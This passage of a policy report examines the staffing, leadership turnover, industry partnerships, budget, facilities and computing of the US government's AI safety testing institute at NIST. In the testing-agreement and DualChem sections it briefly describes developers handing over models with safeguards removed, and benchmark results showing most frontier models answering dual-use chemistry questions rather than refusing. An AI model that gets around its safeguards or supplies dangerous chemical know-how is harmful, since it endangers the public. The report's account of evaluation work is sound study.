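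The claim about technical staff calls for some care because Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) reported that NIST had hired the same 42 people under CHIPS and Science Act provisions for recruiting "scientific, engineering, and professional personnel". Some of them may have had technical backgrounds, even if their jobs involved managing grants. But this affects the description of the semiconductor staff more than the description of the institute.

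The department may have dismissed 73 people rather than 497 partly for legal reasons. Shortly before the dismissals, a federal court in California ruled that OPM lacked the authority to order other agencies to dismiss their employees. OPM also revised its memo to make clear that it was not requiring any dismissals. But the ruling specifically concerned other bodies, including the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs, and an agency could still choose to dismiss people. One of the dismissed employees complained that NIST "apparently doesn't believe the court order applies to it".

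If Axios was right that no technical staff lost their jobs, someone must also have decided whom to keep based on their work. Lutnick's good opinion of NIST's scientists and the public criticism may have helped, but neither he nor the department has explained the smaller number of dismissals.

According to *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026), a court later found the government's mass dismissals of probationary workers illegal but did not order agencies to take many of them back. Some federal workers went through several rounds of dismissal and reinstatement. Others went on paid or unpaid leave after reinstatement and did not return to work until months later, some as late as December 2025. It is unclear how many of NIST's 73 returned. The ruling probably changed little for the institute, because it had few or no dismissed staff to take back.

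### Departures by choice

Far more people left NIST voluntarily than were dismissed. Its workforce shrank by 17 per cent in 2025, compared with about 10 per cent for the civilian government as a whole. Of the more than 700 people who left, 73 were dismissed and about 80 used the deferred resignation programme, which let federal workers resign and keep their full salaries for several months. More than 500 others retired, resigned or left in some other way. Zhang found no formal layoffs at NIST in the government's data.

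NIST also lost cybersecurity experts. Its Computer Security Division had 95 federal employees in February 2025 and within months had lost more than 20 per cent of them to resignation offers, early retirement and buyouts, according to Cybersecurity Dive. About 20 people left, almost as many as worked at the whole institute. The institute could have asked them for help testing models' hacking abilities.

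Departures from the institute itself are harder to count. At least two of the seven people who led it in the spring of 2024, Kelly and Rob Reich, had left by March 2025. Reich, a Stanford political philosopher and senior adviser to the institute, spoke of his work there in the past tense in a talk published that month, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025). He still had his post at Stanford, so he may simply have finished a temporary assignment.

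The later departures that ABC News reported are just as unclear. The estimate of 15 to 24 staff for 2026 does not clarify them, because NIST could have replaced the staff who left.

### A succession of directors

| Director | Time in post | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to 5 February 2025 | Left soon after the change of administration |
| No permanent director | February 2025 to April 2026 | The department chose Collin Burns |
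| Collin Burns | Four days in April 2026 | The administration removed him |
| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | Resigned, with no public reason |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | From July 2026 | Still acting director in early November 2026 |

The institute went without a permanent director for about 14 months after Kelly left. NIST went without one for even longer, because the Senate did not confirm a successor to Locascio until mid-2026. Acting officials also filled many posts below director. A June 2025 presentation by NIST (2025) listed acting heads for its finances, legal office, standards coordination and facilities, among others. Neither the institute nor NIST had a permanent director when the institute was renamed in June 2025 or when the AI Action Plan set out its long list of tasks.

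In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. The White House had him removed after four days, when it realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report that MeriTalk summarised. At the time, the administration was in a legal fight with the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

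The department gave a milder account to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still going through the entry process when the department selected Chris Fall. The two versions differ on whether Burns had started, but the department did not deny choosing him and then changing its mind, and it offered no other reason.

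The dispute with Anthropic is the most likely explanation. Burns's public LinkedIn profile listed his employment there, so the Commerce Department almost certainly knew about it. If the White House learned of it only after he started, the White House and the department had not agreed on who should run the government's main AI testing office.

Fall was a more conventional choice. According to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026), he had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term and spent several years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, before advising the deputy commerce secretary. He resigned on 20 July 2026, after three months as director. Rozen reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department gave no reason.

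A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment "was always intended to be temporary". That may be true, but the department's April announcement called him the "next Director", praised his scientific leadership and mentioned no time limit. If he was only filling in, the institute's only permanent director since Kelly has been Burns, who served four days.

Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting director. He had been sworn in as head of NIST three weeks earlier and kept that job. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, and Raman had already been reviewing candidates. By early November it had not named one, and Raman had been in charge of the institute for longer than Fall had been.

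In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, wrote that the institute had been unable to keep the stable leadership it needed to evaluate commercial AI systems. One of his questions, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), referred to reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. The evidence that Fall was ousted is much weaker than the evidence for Burns. The department said Fall had resigned, and the fact that it gave no reason does not show that anyone forced him out.

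### What insecurity costs

Job insecurity can weaken an office even if nobody is dismissed, for example by deterring recruits. Someone leaving an AI company for the institute may have to take a large pay cut, sell shares and move to another city, and NIST can then dismiss them easily during their first year. A small risk of losing the job within months makes the offer much worse. Burns's removal added another risk for anyone who had worked at Anthropic, one of the few companies whose staff have long experience of testing models for dangerous capabilities.

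There is evidence of this effect elsewhere in the government. A NASA employee told Axios that uncertainty about further cuts had already driven people away (*Cuts drain federal government of technical expertise*, 2025). Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that uncertainty had encouraged many skilled federal workers to leave. In early 2025, Lawfare judged that the planned dismissals at NIST had jeopardized the government's whole effort to recruit AI experts.

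The loss of recruits at the institute itself is an inference, because NIST has not published how many people applied, turned down offers or withdrew. Burns took the job 14 months after the dismissal scare, so it had not deterred everyone. The hiring freeze of January 2025 probably kept out more people than fear did. New hires in 2025 made up no more than 2 per cent of the workforce at any of the science agencies Zhang examined. GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in *Agency Workforce Changes* that the freeze allowed exemptions for national security and public safety. Some of the institute's testing posts might have qualified.

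The risk from probation has fallen, because most people who joined in 2024 would have completed a one-year trial period by the end of 2025. But the FY2027 request includes 34 new posts, more than the institute's estimated current staff. If Congress funds them, most of the institute could again be on probation.

The institute's relationships with companies seem to have survived Kelly's departure, even though testing an unreleased model depends on a developer's trust, which a new director has to earn again. In September 2025, when the institute had no permanent director, NIST reported that it had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security flaws in their systems. Both companies described improvements they had made as a result. The UK institute also took part, so missing the Paris summit had not ended that partnership. Evaluators and company engineers probably do most of this work among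 themselves, so losing an experienced evaluator would probably do more damage than a change of director.

The institute's links with the rest of the government may have suffered more. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, left that role in March 2026, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing cyber vulnerabilities, it did not name the institute among the agencies involved, according to a CNBC report cited in PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). A director with a secure position might have won the institute a role. It is equally possible that the White House preferred agencies with more staff and more experience defending networks.

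Decisions can also stall without a permanent director. An acting director can usually sign the same documents, but has less reason to start a two-year research project or reorganise teams that a successor may want to run differently. Raman also has to run the rest of NIST. The vacancy may have contributed to the halt in hiring in autumn 2026, but the stopgap budget would be enough to explain it. There is no documented case of the institute delaying or cancelling a test because it lacked a director.

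## Help from companies, consortium members and contractors

Companies, universities and nonprofits give the institute access to models, advise it on methods and sometimes build tests for it. With perhaps 15 to 24 employees, the institute could do little frontier testing without this help, though some of it comes from companies whose products the institute tests.

### Five kinds of outside help

| Arrangement | What the institute can get | Does the government pay? | Example |
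|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium membership | Advice, comments on drafts, sometimes data or tools | No | The NIST AI Consortium |
| Cooperative research agreement with one partner | A joint project, such as a new test | No | Scale AI |
| Testing agreement | Models to test before and after release | NIST has announced no payment | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| Contract or grant | Work that NIST orders or supports | Yes | The outside services in the FY2027 request |
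| Donated access or computing | Use of a model, data or computers | No | Chatbots that companies lend to NIST researchers |

A cooperative research agreement is a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside party share staff, equipment or data. The government is not allowed to pay the outside party, so an office with little money can still sign as many agreements as its staff have time to manage. Consortium members sign a version of the same contract to join a large group with general aims, whereas a single partner works with the institute on a particular project.

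A contract gives the institute more control, because the institute decides what it wants and can refuse to pay for bad work. At IFP's rates, a $10 million budget would include about $850,000 for contracts and grants, roughly the cost of two of the institute's own staff.

NIST as a whole can spend much more on outside help than the institute can. According to Cummings, NIST and MITRE set up two research centres in December 2025 with $20 million in initial funding. That is twice the institute's yearly allocation, but at least one centre works on manufacturing productivity and would be of little use to a team testing frontier models.

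### How the consortium works

NIST invited organisations to join the AI Safety Institute Consortium on 2 November 2023, a day after the Commerce Department announced the institute. In the notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST said it planned to use members' "additional resources and capabilities" to carry out Biden's executive order. The consortium's tasks included developing benchmarks for harmful capabilities, testing environments, red-teaming methods and tools for authenticating digital content. These tasks made up a large part of what the order had asked NIST itself to do.

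Members had to contribute either expertise in at least one of seventeen fields, from red-teaming to economic analysis, or models, data, infrastructure or space for meetings and visiting researchers. The notice asked for these contributions in kind and did not mention a membership fee. Each applicant wrote a letter describing what it would contribute, and NIST accepted complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis.

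NIST received more than 600 letters of interest in joining the consortium by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023, later updated). *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* (Crouse, 2024) reported that NIST initially chose about 200 organisations. Membership later passed 280.

It is harder to say what the consortium's members produced. When NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026, it credited them with "laying a foundation for global AI metrology", the science of measurement, but did not name a benchmark, guideline or tool they had finished. Some of their work may have gone into documents that NIST published under its own name. The consortium had evidently slowed or stopped by July 2026, when NIST wrote in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August.

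The relaunched consortium has six task groups. Four are to produce draft standards, templates for documenting models and datasets, a tool kit for assessing risks, and a list of the main gaps in evaluation science. A fifth works with the intelligence agencies' research arm on flaws in language models, such as leaks of sensitive information. Only the sixth, a group on chemical and biological security that NIST is restarting from the old consortium, clearly overlaps with the institute's tests for weapons risks.

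### Why 280 members are not a testing team

NIST's list of consortium members includes Anthropic and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, as well as Boeing, the Bank Policy Institute and a seed company called Beck's Superior Hybrids. A seed company may know a lot about how farmers could use AI, but it is unlikely to know whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. Any member can also meet its obligations by lending an expert to comment on drafts, without running any government tests.

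The consortium's rules allow members to describe their role publicly only in prescribed wording, which includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". The consortium can therefore improve the institute's methods, but it does not increase the number of commercial models the government tests.

Managing the members also takes time. NIST screens every applicant, and each member's agreement must name everyone who helps, even temporarily. A new person cannot start until NIST has signed an amendment. In 2026 every existing member also had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope. Members who want to publish an opinion article about the work must clear it with NIST first. Other NIST offices handle much of this paperwork, but someone with technical knowledge still has to organise the research.

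The hours that members' experts worked, the tests they built and the models they supplied would be better measures of capacity than the number of members, which is a poor guide to any of them. In February 2025 Meyer noted that Apple and Meta had signed up to help the institute but that Elon Musk's xAI had not. But xAI was one of the companies that agreed in 2026 to let the institute test their models before release, and NIST did not name Apple or Meta among them.

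### The 2023 dispute over research grants

The institute's first plan to pay outsiders ran into trouble before it had a director. On 2 November 2023, NIST staff told House Science Committee staff that the agency intended to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups, apparently without competition or public notice. A committee spokesperson gave this account in the news story *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. NIST then did not mention the plan at a public listening session on 17 November or in a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

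Three days after that briefing, six committee members from both parties, led by the chairman, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. They worried that the institute might fund organisations outside government that did not have to be open about their research, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). They also complained that AI safety groups often "hide behind secrecy" and make claims without evidence, and they wanted NIST to hold grant recipients to the same scientific standards as anyone else.

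The letter did not name the two groups. Two unnamed people in the field said one was the RAND Corporation, a think tank whose senior staff had advised extensively on Biden's executive order. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a funder that gives heavily to work on catastrophic risks. The letter cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review.

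A NIST spokesperson replied that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". The agency would not say whether it had told the committee about RAND. In a Wired article reposted by AIPressRoom, it said it would answer the letter "through the appropriate channels". On 19 December it asked outside experts and companies for advice on evaluating and red-teaming models, though it may have planned this request before the letter arrived.

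The members were right about the process, because an open competition lets rival researchers apply and gives the public a reason to believe that the winner had the best proposal. But a competition takes months, and the executive order had given NIST 270 days for several of its tasks. An office with almost no staff had a strong practical reason to go straight to people it already knew. The interests of outsiders other than AI companies also matter, since a think tank's donors may care a great deal about which dangers the government chooses to measure.

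### What developers agree to

The institute's most valuable help comes from its testing agreements, because it cannot buy access to an unreleased model. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum that set up a way for the institute to get access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda also covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work closely with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

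Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, so the terms can change with the government's priorities as well as the companies'.

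Developers often give the institute versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. When a public model refuses to answer a question about making a toxin, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answer. The difference becomes important if someone later finds a way around the safeguards. For a closed model, only the developer can supply a version with fewer safeguards. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part.

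Forty evaluations is a lot for such a small office, although NIST did not say how long or thorough each one was. The companies' cooperation and help from other agencies probably explain much of how the office completed so many. NIST has not announced any penalty for a company that stops cooperating, or any requirement that either side publish the results.

Access can also come with limits on its use. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference* is a contract for companies that lend chatbots to ARIA, a NIST research programme outside the institute that studies AI's risks and effects. Under it, NIST may study the systems but not test them for oversight or certification. This makes lending less risky for companies, but it also prevents the government from using what it learns to approve or reject their products.

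### DualChem, a test built with Scale AI

Scale AI, a company that builds evaluation tools for government and business, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem on 28 October 2026. It was the first benchmark from a cooperative research agreement that the company and the institute announced in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale asked which areas of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

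DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules. Experts compiled the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic, and their answers could be used for good or harm. For example, a question might be about a process that could make either a useful material or a dangerous one. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise and refuse.

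Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. They usually answered even when they had identified a question as dual-use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. The results are useful evidence about the models' safeguards, but weaker evidence about how much the models would help a novice, which Scale also wanted to study, because someone with a correct answer may still fail in the laboratory.

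The institute got a good deal, since it received a specialised test without having to pay Scale or hire its own chemists to write 600 questions. But the first benchmark took 20 months to appear, and frontier models changed a great deal in that time. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could "easily" build more tests in any field the government cares about. He may be right, but Scale has a commercial interest in saying so. Fenkell added that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions, and that work still needs experts on the public payroll.

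### Can the institute rely on the companies it tests?

The argument that these arrangements create a conflict of interest starts from the institute's dependence on companies for access to models and for some of its expertise. It clearly needs them for access to unreleased models and versions without safeguards, but not for models that anyone can download, including many Chinese ones. Its dependence on companies' expertise is more a matter of budget, because it could replace some of that expertise by hiring.

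Companies have a stake in the results. A bad result could delay a release, put off customers or lead to calls for regulation, and a good one could help sales. Companies that build tests can have a stake too. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in June 2025. There is no sign that Meta influenced DualChem, but a government would be careless to choose test-builders without considering who owns them.

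Critics conclude from these two premises that the results may favour the companies. A developer could supply a model too late for a thorough test, or hold back its most worrying version. Evaluators who expect to need the company's help again soon might judge close cases in its favour. Experts from industry might also steer a test towards dangers that their companies already handle well, without meaning to mislead. None of this would require anyone to falsify a score, so it would be difficult to detect from outside. There is no documented case of the institute softening a finding to please a developer.

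One reply is that shared methods let others check the work. On 24 November 2026 the institute released NIST's draft guide *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment. "SI" stands for superintelligence, and uplift is the extra help a person gets from a model. If the institute follows a public method, outside researchers can object to a weak test before the institute uses it on anything important. But they cannot tell whether the institute applied the method properly unless it also publishes its results. Some secrecy is also unavoidable. Scale, for example, keeps DualChem's data private because models that have seen a test's questions can score well without having the ability it measures.

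Another reply is that the institute has several partners. With five developers under agreement, it can lose one and still test the others' models, and a company has good reason to complain if a test favours its rivals. This protects against favouritism towards any one company, but it does much less when the companies want the same thing, such as an easy test or a quiet report. The companies are also working together more closely. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the White House has a safety accord with six frontier developers and that the industry may get permission to set up its own body to write safety and security standards. If the institute then had to test models against those standards, having several partners would offer little protection.

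The most practical reply is that the institute cannot test unreleased models without access to them. As long as cooperation is voluntary, refusing the companies' help would leave the government knowing less, and a test with some risk of bias is usually better than none. This justifies accepting the access, but not trusting every result that comes from it. The institute could reduce the risk at little cost by publishing which models it received, how long it had them, which versions the developer withheld and whether the developer asked for changes to the report. Only a legal right of access would remove the dependence on companies. A larger budget would not, as the UK institute found when Anthropic reportedly withheld a model from it.

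### A foundation for private money

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* (2025), or EPIC Act, would give NIST another source of outside help by creating a nonprofit Foundation for Standards and Metrology. The foundation would operate outside the government and take gifts from companies, philanthropies and other donors. Similar foundations already support the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, among others, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* (2024), a summary of an earlier version of the bill.

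The foundation could pay for research, benchmarks and better facilities. It could also fund fellowships, travel, housing and health insurance for people who work at NIST but are not its employees. This could bring the institute more visiting researchers and larger joint projects with industry. But IFP expects the institute to still need appropriations for its core work, which seems right, since a donor can stop giving at any time.

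The bill has several safeguards against donors' influence:

- Eleven voting members would run the board, and none of them could be Commerce Department employees. NIST's director would attend without a vote.
- The commerce secretary would appoint the first members, if possible from a list drawn up with the National Academies. After that the board would fill its own vacancies.
- The bylaws would have to include conflict-of-interest rules and "appropriate limits" on donors' power to decide how the foundation uses their gifts.
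- Nobody at the foundation could exercise administrative control over a federal employee.

These rules would stop a donor from giving orders to an evaluator. They would do less to prevent subtler influence, because the board would decide which limits are "appropriate" and the bill reserves a seat on it for the private sector. If an AI company paid for a fellowship programme that supplied a third of the people testing its models, the institute could worry about losing the money even if the company gave no instructions. The compulsory fees in the Great American AI Act would carry less of this risk. A gift from a philanthropy would avoid the commercial conflict of interest but could revive the committee's 2023 complaint about RAND and its funder.

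A sensible compromise would be to let AI developers give only to a general fund, with no say over which projects it supports, and not to use their money to fund anyone who tests their models. The foundation could still spend the money on work with less at stake for the donor, such as basic research on measurement.

The bill has had broad support but made little progress. FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to foster public-private partnerships for NIST reintroduced in House, Senate* reports that the House Science Committee approved a version by voice vote in June 2024 and that four former NIST directors backed it, but it did not become law. Members of both parties reintroduced it in both chambers in April 2025. AIP's tracker page, *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025*, lists no other action on the House bill. The House Science Committee approved ten AI bills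 in June 2026, including the one to write the institute into law, but the foundation bill was not among them.

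## Buildings, laboratories and computing

Many of NIST's laboratories have leaking roofs, unreliable power and poor control of temperature and humidity. Its physicists and chemists have lost much working time as a result. These problems have probably done much less harm to the AI Safety Institute, whose evaluators work mostly on computers and have offices in Washington and San Francisco. They depend more on computing power and secure rooms.

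### The state of the two campuses

NIST has a lot of deferred maintenance, meaning overdue upkeep and repairs, at its headquarters in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and its smaller campus in Boulder, Colorado. Construction began at Boulder in 1951 and at Gaithersburg in 1961. NIST has never renovated the vast majority of its laboratories, according to Physics Today's *Urgent measures are needed to shore up NIST’s crumbling facilities* (2023).

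At Congress's request, NIST commissioned a study from the National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering. The resulting *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023) is based on ten committee meetings, tours of both campuses and conversations with researchers there. It relies on NIST's own condition scores and cost estimates. The committee reviewed the estimates but did not have time to rank the buildings' needs itself.

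The score compares the cost of repairing a building with the cost of replacing it:

condition score = 1 − (repair cost ÷ replacement cost)

The National Academies found that 63 per cent of NIST's research buildings and 69 per cent of its other buildings missed the Commerce Department's targets for their condition. The targets are 90 per cent for research buildings and 80 per cent for the others. The score is the building's replacement cost minus the cost of the repairs it needs, as a percentage of the replacement cost, so a building that would cost $100 million to replace and needs $15 million of repairs scores 85 per cent.

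A building can miss its target without being in bad shape, but NIST also estimated that 86 per cent of its technical staff worked in laboratories in poor or critical condition. NIST hires contractors to assess repairs by visual inspection, according to the Department of Commerce's *RSI Text for DM&R* (2024). A 1960s laboratory in good repair may score well but still be too humid or dusty for modern measurements.

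The National Academies gave many examples of how poor facilities disrupted NIST's work. The Boulder campus had 20 power outages or surges between August 2019 and April 2020. NIST estimated that they cost $9 million and lost researchers 47,000 hours of work, about 23 years for one person working full time. A Boulder laboratory delivered radiation sensors for national security months late because static electricity in the dry winter air kept damaging them. Physics Today reported that hot-water pipes at the Gaithersburg headquarters failed 13 times in 11 months and flooded 40 per cent of the offices.

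Researchers told the committee that they lost 10 to 40 per cent of their productivity to such problems, and typically about 20 per cent. Skip Vaughn, then NIST's chief facilities officer, calculated that the agency was losing $138 million of research a year, about 14 per cent of its laboratory budget at the time. These estimates may be high, because they rely on staff's memories and come from an agency that wanted money for repairs. Even at this rate, five years of losses would total $690 million. NIST's renovation plan costs more than seven times as much, which contradicts Physics Today's report that a complete renovation would pay for itself in less than five years.

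### Billions in repairs, $34 million a year

The National Academies put NIST's backlog of deferred maintenance and repair at $1.5 billion in 2022 prices. Clearing it would still leave many laboratories unsuitable for modern research, so NIST also planned 30 renovation and construction projects, costing about $5.1 billion over at least 12 years. The National Academies supported spending $300 million to $400 million a year on these projects, and another $120 million to $150 million on maintenance and smaller repairs.

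A more recent official source, *NIST Facilities and Boulder Campus Wildfire Preparedness* (Vanek, 2026), put the "mission-critical" backlog at $678 million. That figure covers only what Vanek described as the first wave of essential projects, so it doesn't mean that NIST has cleared more than half of the $1.5 billion.

Congress funds NIST's buildings through an account called Construction of Research Facilities. One part pays for maintenance and for projects expected to cost less than $5 million, and the other pays for larger projects and new buildings, according to the National Academies' *Glossary*. NIST last received money for the larger projects in 2018.

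The administration requested $87.8 million for the account for FY2027, all of it for maintenance and smaller projects. Gates and Szakal showed that $53.8 million of this would go to yearly operating costs, leaving $34.0 million for projects such as ventilation, roof repairs, lifts and emergency work.

| Fiscal year | Money for NIST's own buildings | Yearly running costs | Left for projects | Years to clear $678 million at that rate |
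|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2025 | $87.8 million | About $53 million | About $34 million | 20 |
| FY2026 | $128.0 million | About $53 million | About $75 million | 9 |
| FY2027 (request) | $87.8 million | $53.8 million | $34.0 million | 20 |

The last column is optimistic, because it assumes that prices stay the same, nothing else breaks and all the project money goes to the backlog. At $34 million a year, the $1.5 billion backlog would take 44 years to clear. The FY2026 figure may also be slightly too favourable. Vanek put running costs at $53 million, but in the same month Gates and Szakal put them at about $57 million, which would leave $71 million for projects.

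The improvement in FY2026 came from Congress, which provided $40.2 million more than the $87.8 million NIST had again requested. This brought spending on maintenance and smaller repairs into the range the National Academies recommended, though that range was in 2022 prices. Congress also put $257.9 million into the account for construction projects outside NIST, twice what it provided for the agency's own buildings.

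The administration's FY2027 request would cut funding for NIST's buildings by almost a third, to $87.8 million, undoing the increase, while more than doubling the institute's budget. The House committee's bill has the same amount for buildings.

### Whether the buildings limited AI testing

Building problems have interrupted at least one kind of AI testing at NIST. Some electrical equipment at Gaithersburg was so unsafe that staff had to cut a building's power before working on it. The National Academies found that month-long yearly shutdowns stopped NIST's tests of commercial face-recognition software and delayed results that law enforcement uses.

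Another part of NIST runs those tests. The institute would have the same problem only if it relied on computers in one of the affected buildings. If it rents computers elsewhere, its evaluators can keep working through a power failure in Gaithersburg.

The institute's offices in other cities may not fully protect it from NIST's infrastructure problems, because they could still depend on NIST's network. NIST's facilities office also looks after the agency's IT infrastructure, which the National Academies said had significant deferred maintenance. A poor connection can slow or interrupt a test that sends thousands of questions to a model. NIST wanted to build a new combined data centre and parking garage at Gaithersburg, but it ranked the project eighth on its list of major works and has had no money for major works since 2018.

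The institute's chemistry and biology work is a possible exception. Most of its tests can run on a computer, but if a model designs a new molecule, someone may have to make it to test the design. NIST has an automated biology laboratory that could help, but the laboratory's staff told the National Academies that changes in temperature and humidity made their research about four times slower than expected. The institute could avoid such delays by using another agency's laboratory, although it would have to fit in with that agency's priorities.

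Some advocates think the condition of NIST's buildings has already hurt its AI work. In *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, a memo for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto cites a March 2024 Washington Post story on the subject and argues that the FY2024 budget cut greatly increased the maintenance backlog and caused "major operational challenges" for NIST's AI work. The claim about the backlog is plausible, because maintenance and repair funding fell by about a third, from $130 million in FY2023 to $87.8 million. The memo gives no example to support the claim about operational challenges.

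### Shared costs, hiring and reputation

The upkeep of NIST's buildings could also use some of the institute's money. In 2023 NIST's laboratory programmes paid 31 per cent of their budgets into a fund for shared costs, which include maintenance, security, finance and human resources. The institute's money comes from the same account as the laboratories', so it presumably pays too. At that rate, it would pay $3.1 million from a $10 million budget. It would have to pay for many of these services anyway, though, and the estimate that $10 million supports 22 people already allows for such costs.

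If NIST raised the rate to pay for more repairs, each extra percentage point would cost the institute $100,000 a year. Jason Boehm, then NIST's chief of staff, told Physics Today that raising it enough to make real progress on the backlog would reduce the agency's research to "unacceptable levels". There is little sign that Congress took money from the institute to fund repairs. In FY2026 Congress increased funding for the buildings and cut the laboratories' budget, but left the institute's limit unchanged.

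The evidence that poor buildings hurt recruitment is stronger, but it comes from scientists who need specialised laboratories. The National Academies described a quantum imaging project in Gaithersburg that could not go ahead because of unstable temperatures, which led two early-career researchers to leave. Taylor (2024) reported in *Decaying Facilities Threaten NIST’s Physics Labs, Panel Finds* that a later panel found similar harm to hiring at Boulder's physics laboratories, especially for the most competitive candidates. A software engineer considering a job in San Francisco would probably care much more about pay and job security. But Vaughn had heard of NIST staff telling others not to apply, and such advice could put off people who would never work in the bad buildings.

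Vaughn also worried that visiting scientists who saw the laboratories would eventually question NIST's results. The laboratories' condition does not seem to have discouraged AI companies, since three more signed testing agreements in 2026. A company about to share an unreleased model has more reason to ask about NIST's computer security than about the state of its laboratories.

### Whose computers the institute uses

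The institute's computing needs depend on the model being tested. A company usually keeps a closed model on its own machines, so evaluators send it questions over a network and need computers mainly to run the scaffolding and score the answers. Developers have therefore almost certainly supplied most of the computing for the institute's tests of unreleased models. This saves the institute money, but a developer can limit the number of questions and may be able to record them.

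The institute can download an open-weight model and run it on its own or rented machines. The developer then doesn't see the institute's questions, but the institute has to pay for the computing. IFP's cost model would allot about $680,000 a year for this in a $10 million budget, enough to rent about 26 specialised chips all year at an illustrative price of $3 an hour each. A large model can need eight or more chips, so the institute could run perhaps three such models at once. Long tests of autonomous agents, or further training to find out what a model could do, could use up this capacity quickly.

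The institute could have bought or rented some computing with its award from the Technology Modernization Fund. NIST's requested increase for FY2027 includes about three times as much for outside services as for equipment, so NIST seems to be planning to rent more computing than it buys, although some of those services would be unrelated to computing. The Department of Energy could also lend the institute time on its supercomputers, most likely for joint tests of weapons risks. It is unclear how much of the institute's computing has come from each source.

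A larger budget could solve most of these problems fairly quickly, since an office can rent computers within days. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a 2026 commentary in Transformer, summed up what the institute lacked as money, authority and influence.

### Secure rooms

Secure space takes longer to arrange because a room for highly classified work needs controlled entry, protection against eavesdropping and computers on a separate network, and security officials have to approve it before use. NIST advertised for hackers with top secret clearances and the companies' agreements allow classified tests, so the institute evidently expected its staff to work in such rooms, whether its own or another agency's. Demand for secure space is likely to grow. A 2026 executive order set up a new classified government assessment of frontier AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From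 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

For a classified test, the developer also has to install the model on a system approved for classified work. Computers that hold classified information do not connect to the public internet, so evaluators cannot send their questions to the developer's ordinary servers. The approved system must have enough specialised chips to run the model, and the developer will want assurances that nobody can copy the weights.

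An intelligence agency or an Energy Department laboratory may already have suitable rooms and computers. The institute could borrow them to avoid the cost of building its own, but it would have to wait its turn. That could be a serious problem when a developer plans to release a model within weeks.

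## What the limits meant for its credibility

A testing body is credible if outsiders have good reason to believe its results. For the institute, that depends on five things, and a larger budget would have helped with some much more than others.

| Part of credibility | What it means for the institute | Would more money have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical competence | Its staff can design sound tests, run them and interpret the results | Mostly, through more specialists, more computing and privately built tests |
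| Access to models | It gets the most important models in time, and in versions with fewer safeguards | Only for models that anyone can buy or download |
| Independence | It can report findings that its superiors or the developers dislike | No |
| Continuity | Its people and methods stay long enough for results to be comparable | Partly: pay helps to keep staff, but not a director whom the White House wants to remove |
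| Published results | Outsiders can read the findings and check them | Partly: reports take staff time, but they also need permission |

### Two American models in late 2024

In late 2024 the institute and its UK counterpart each tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Both institutes gave the developers their first findings before the models came out. But they did not publish their summary of the Claude tests, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, until 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic had released the model.

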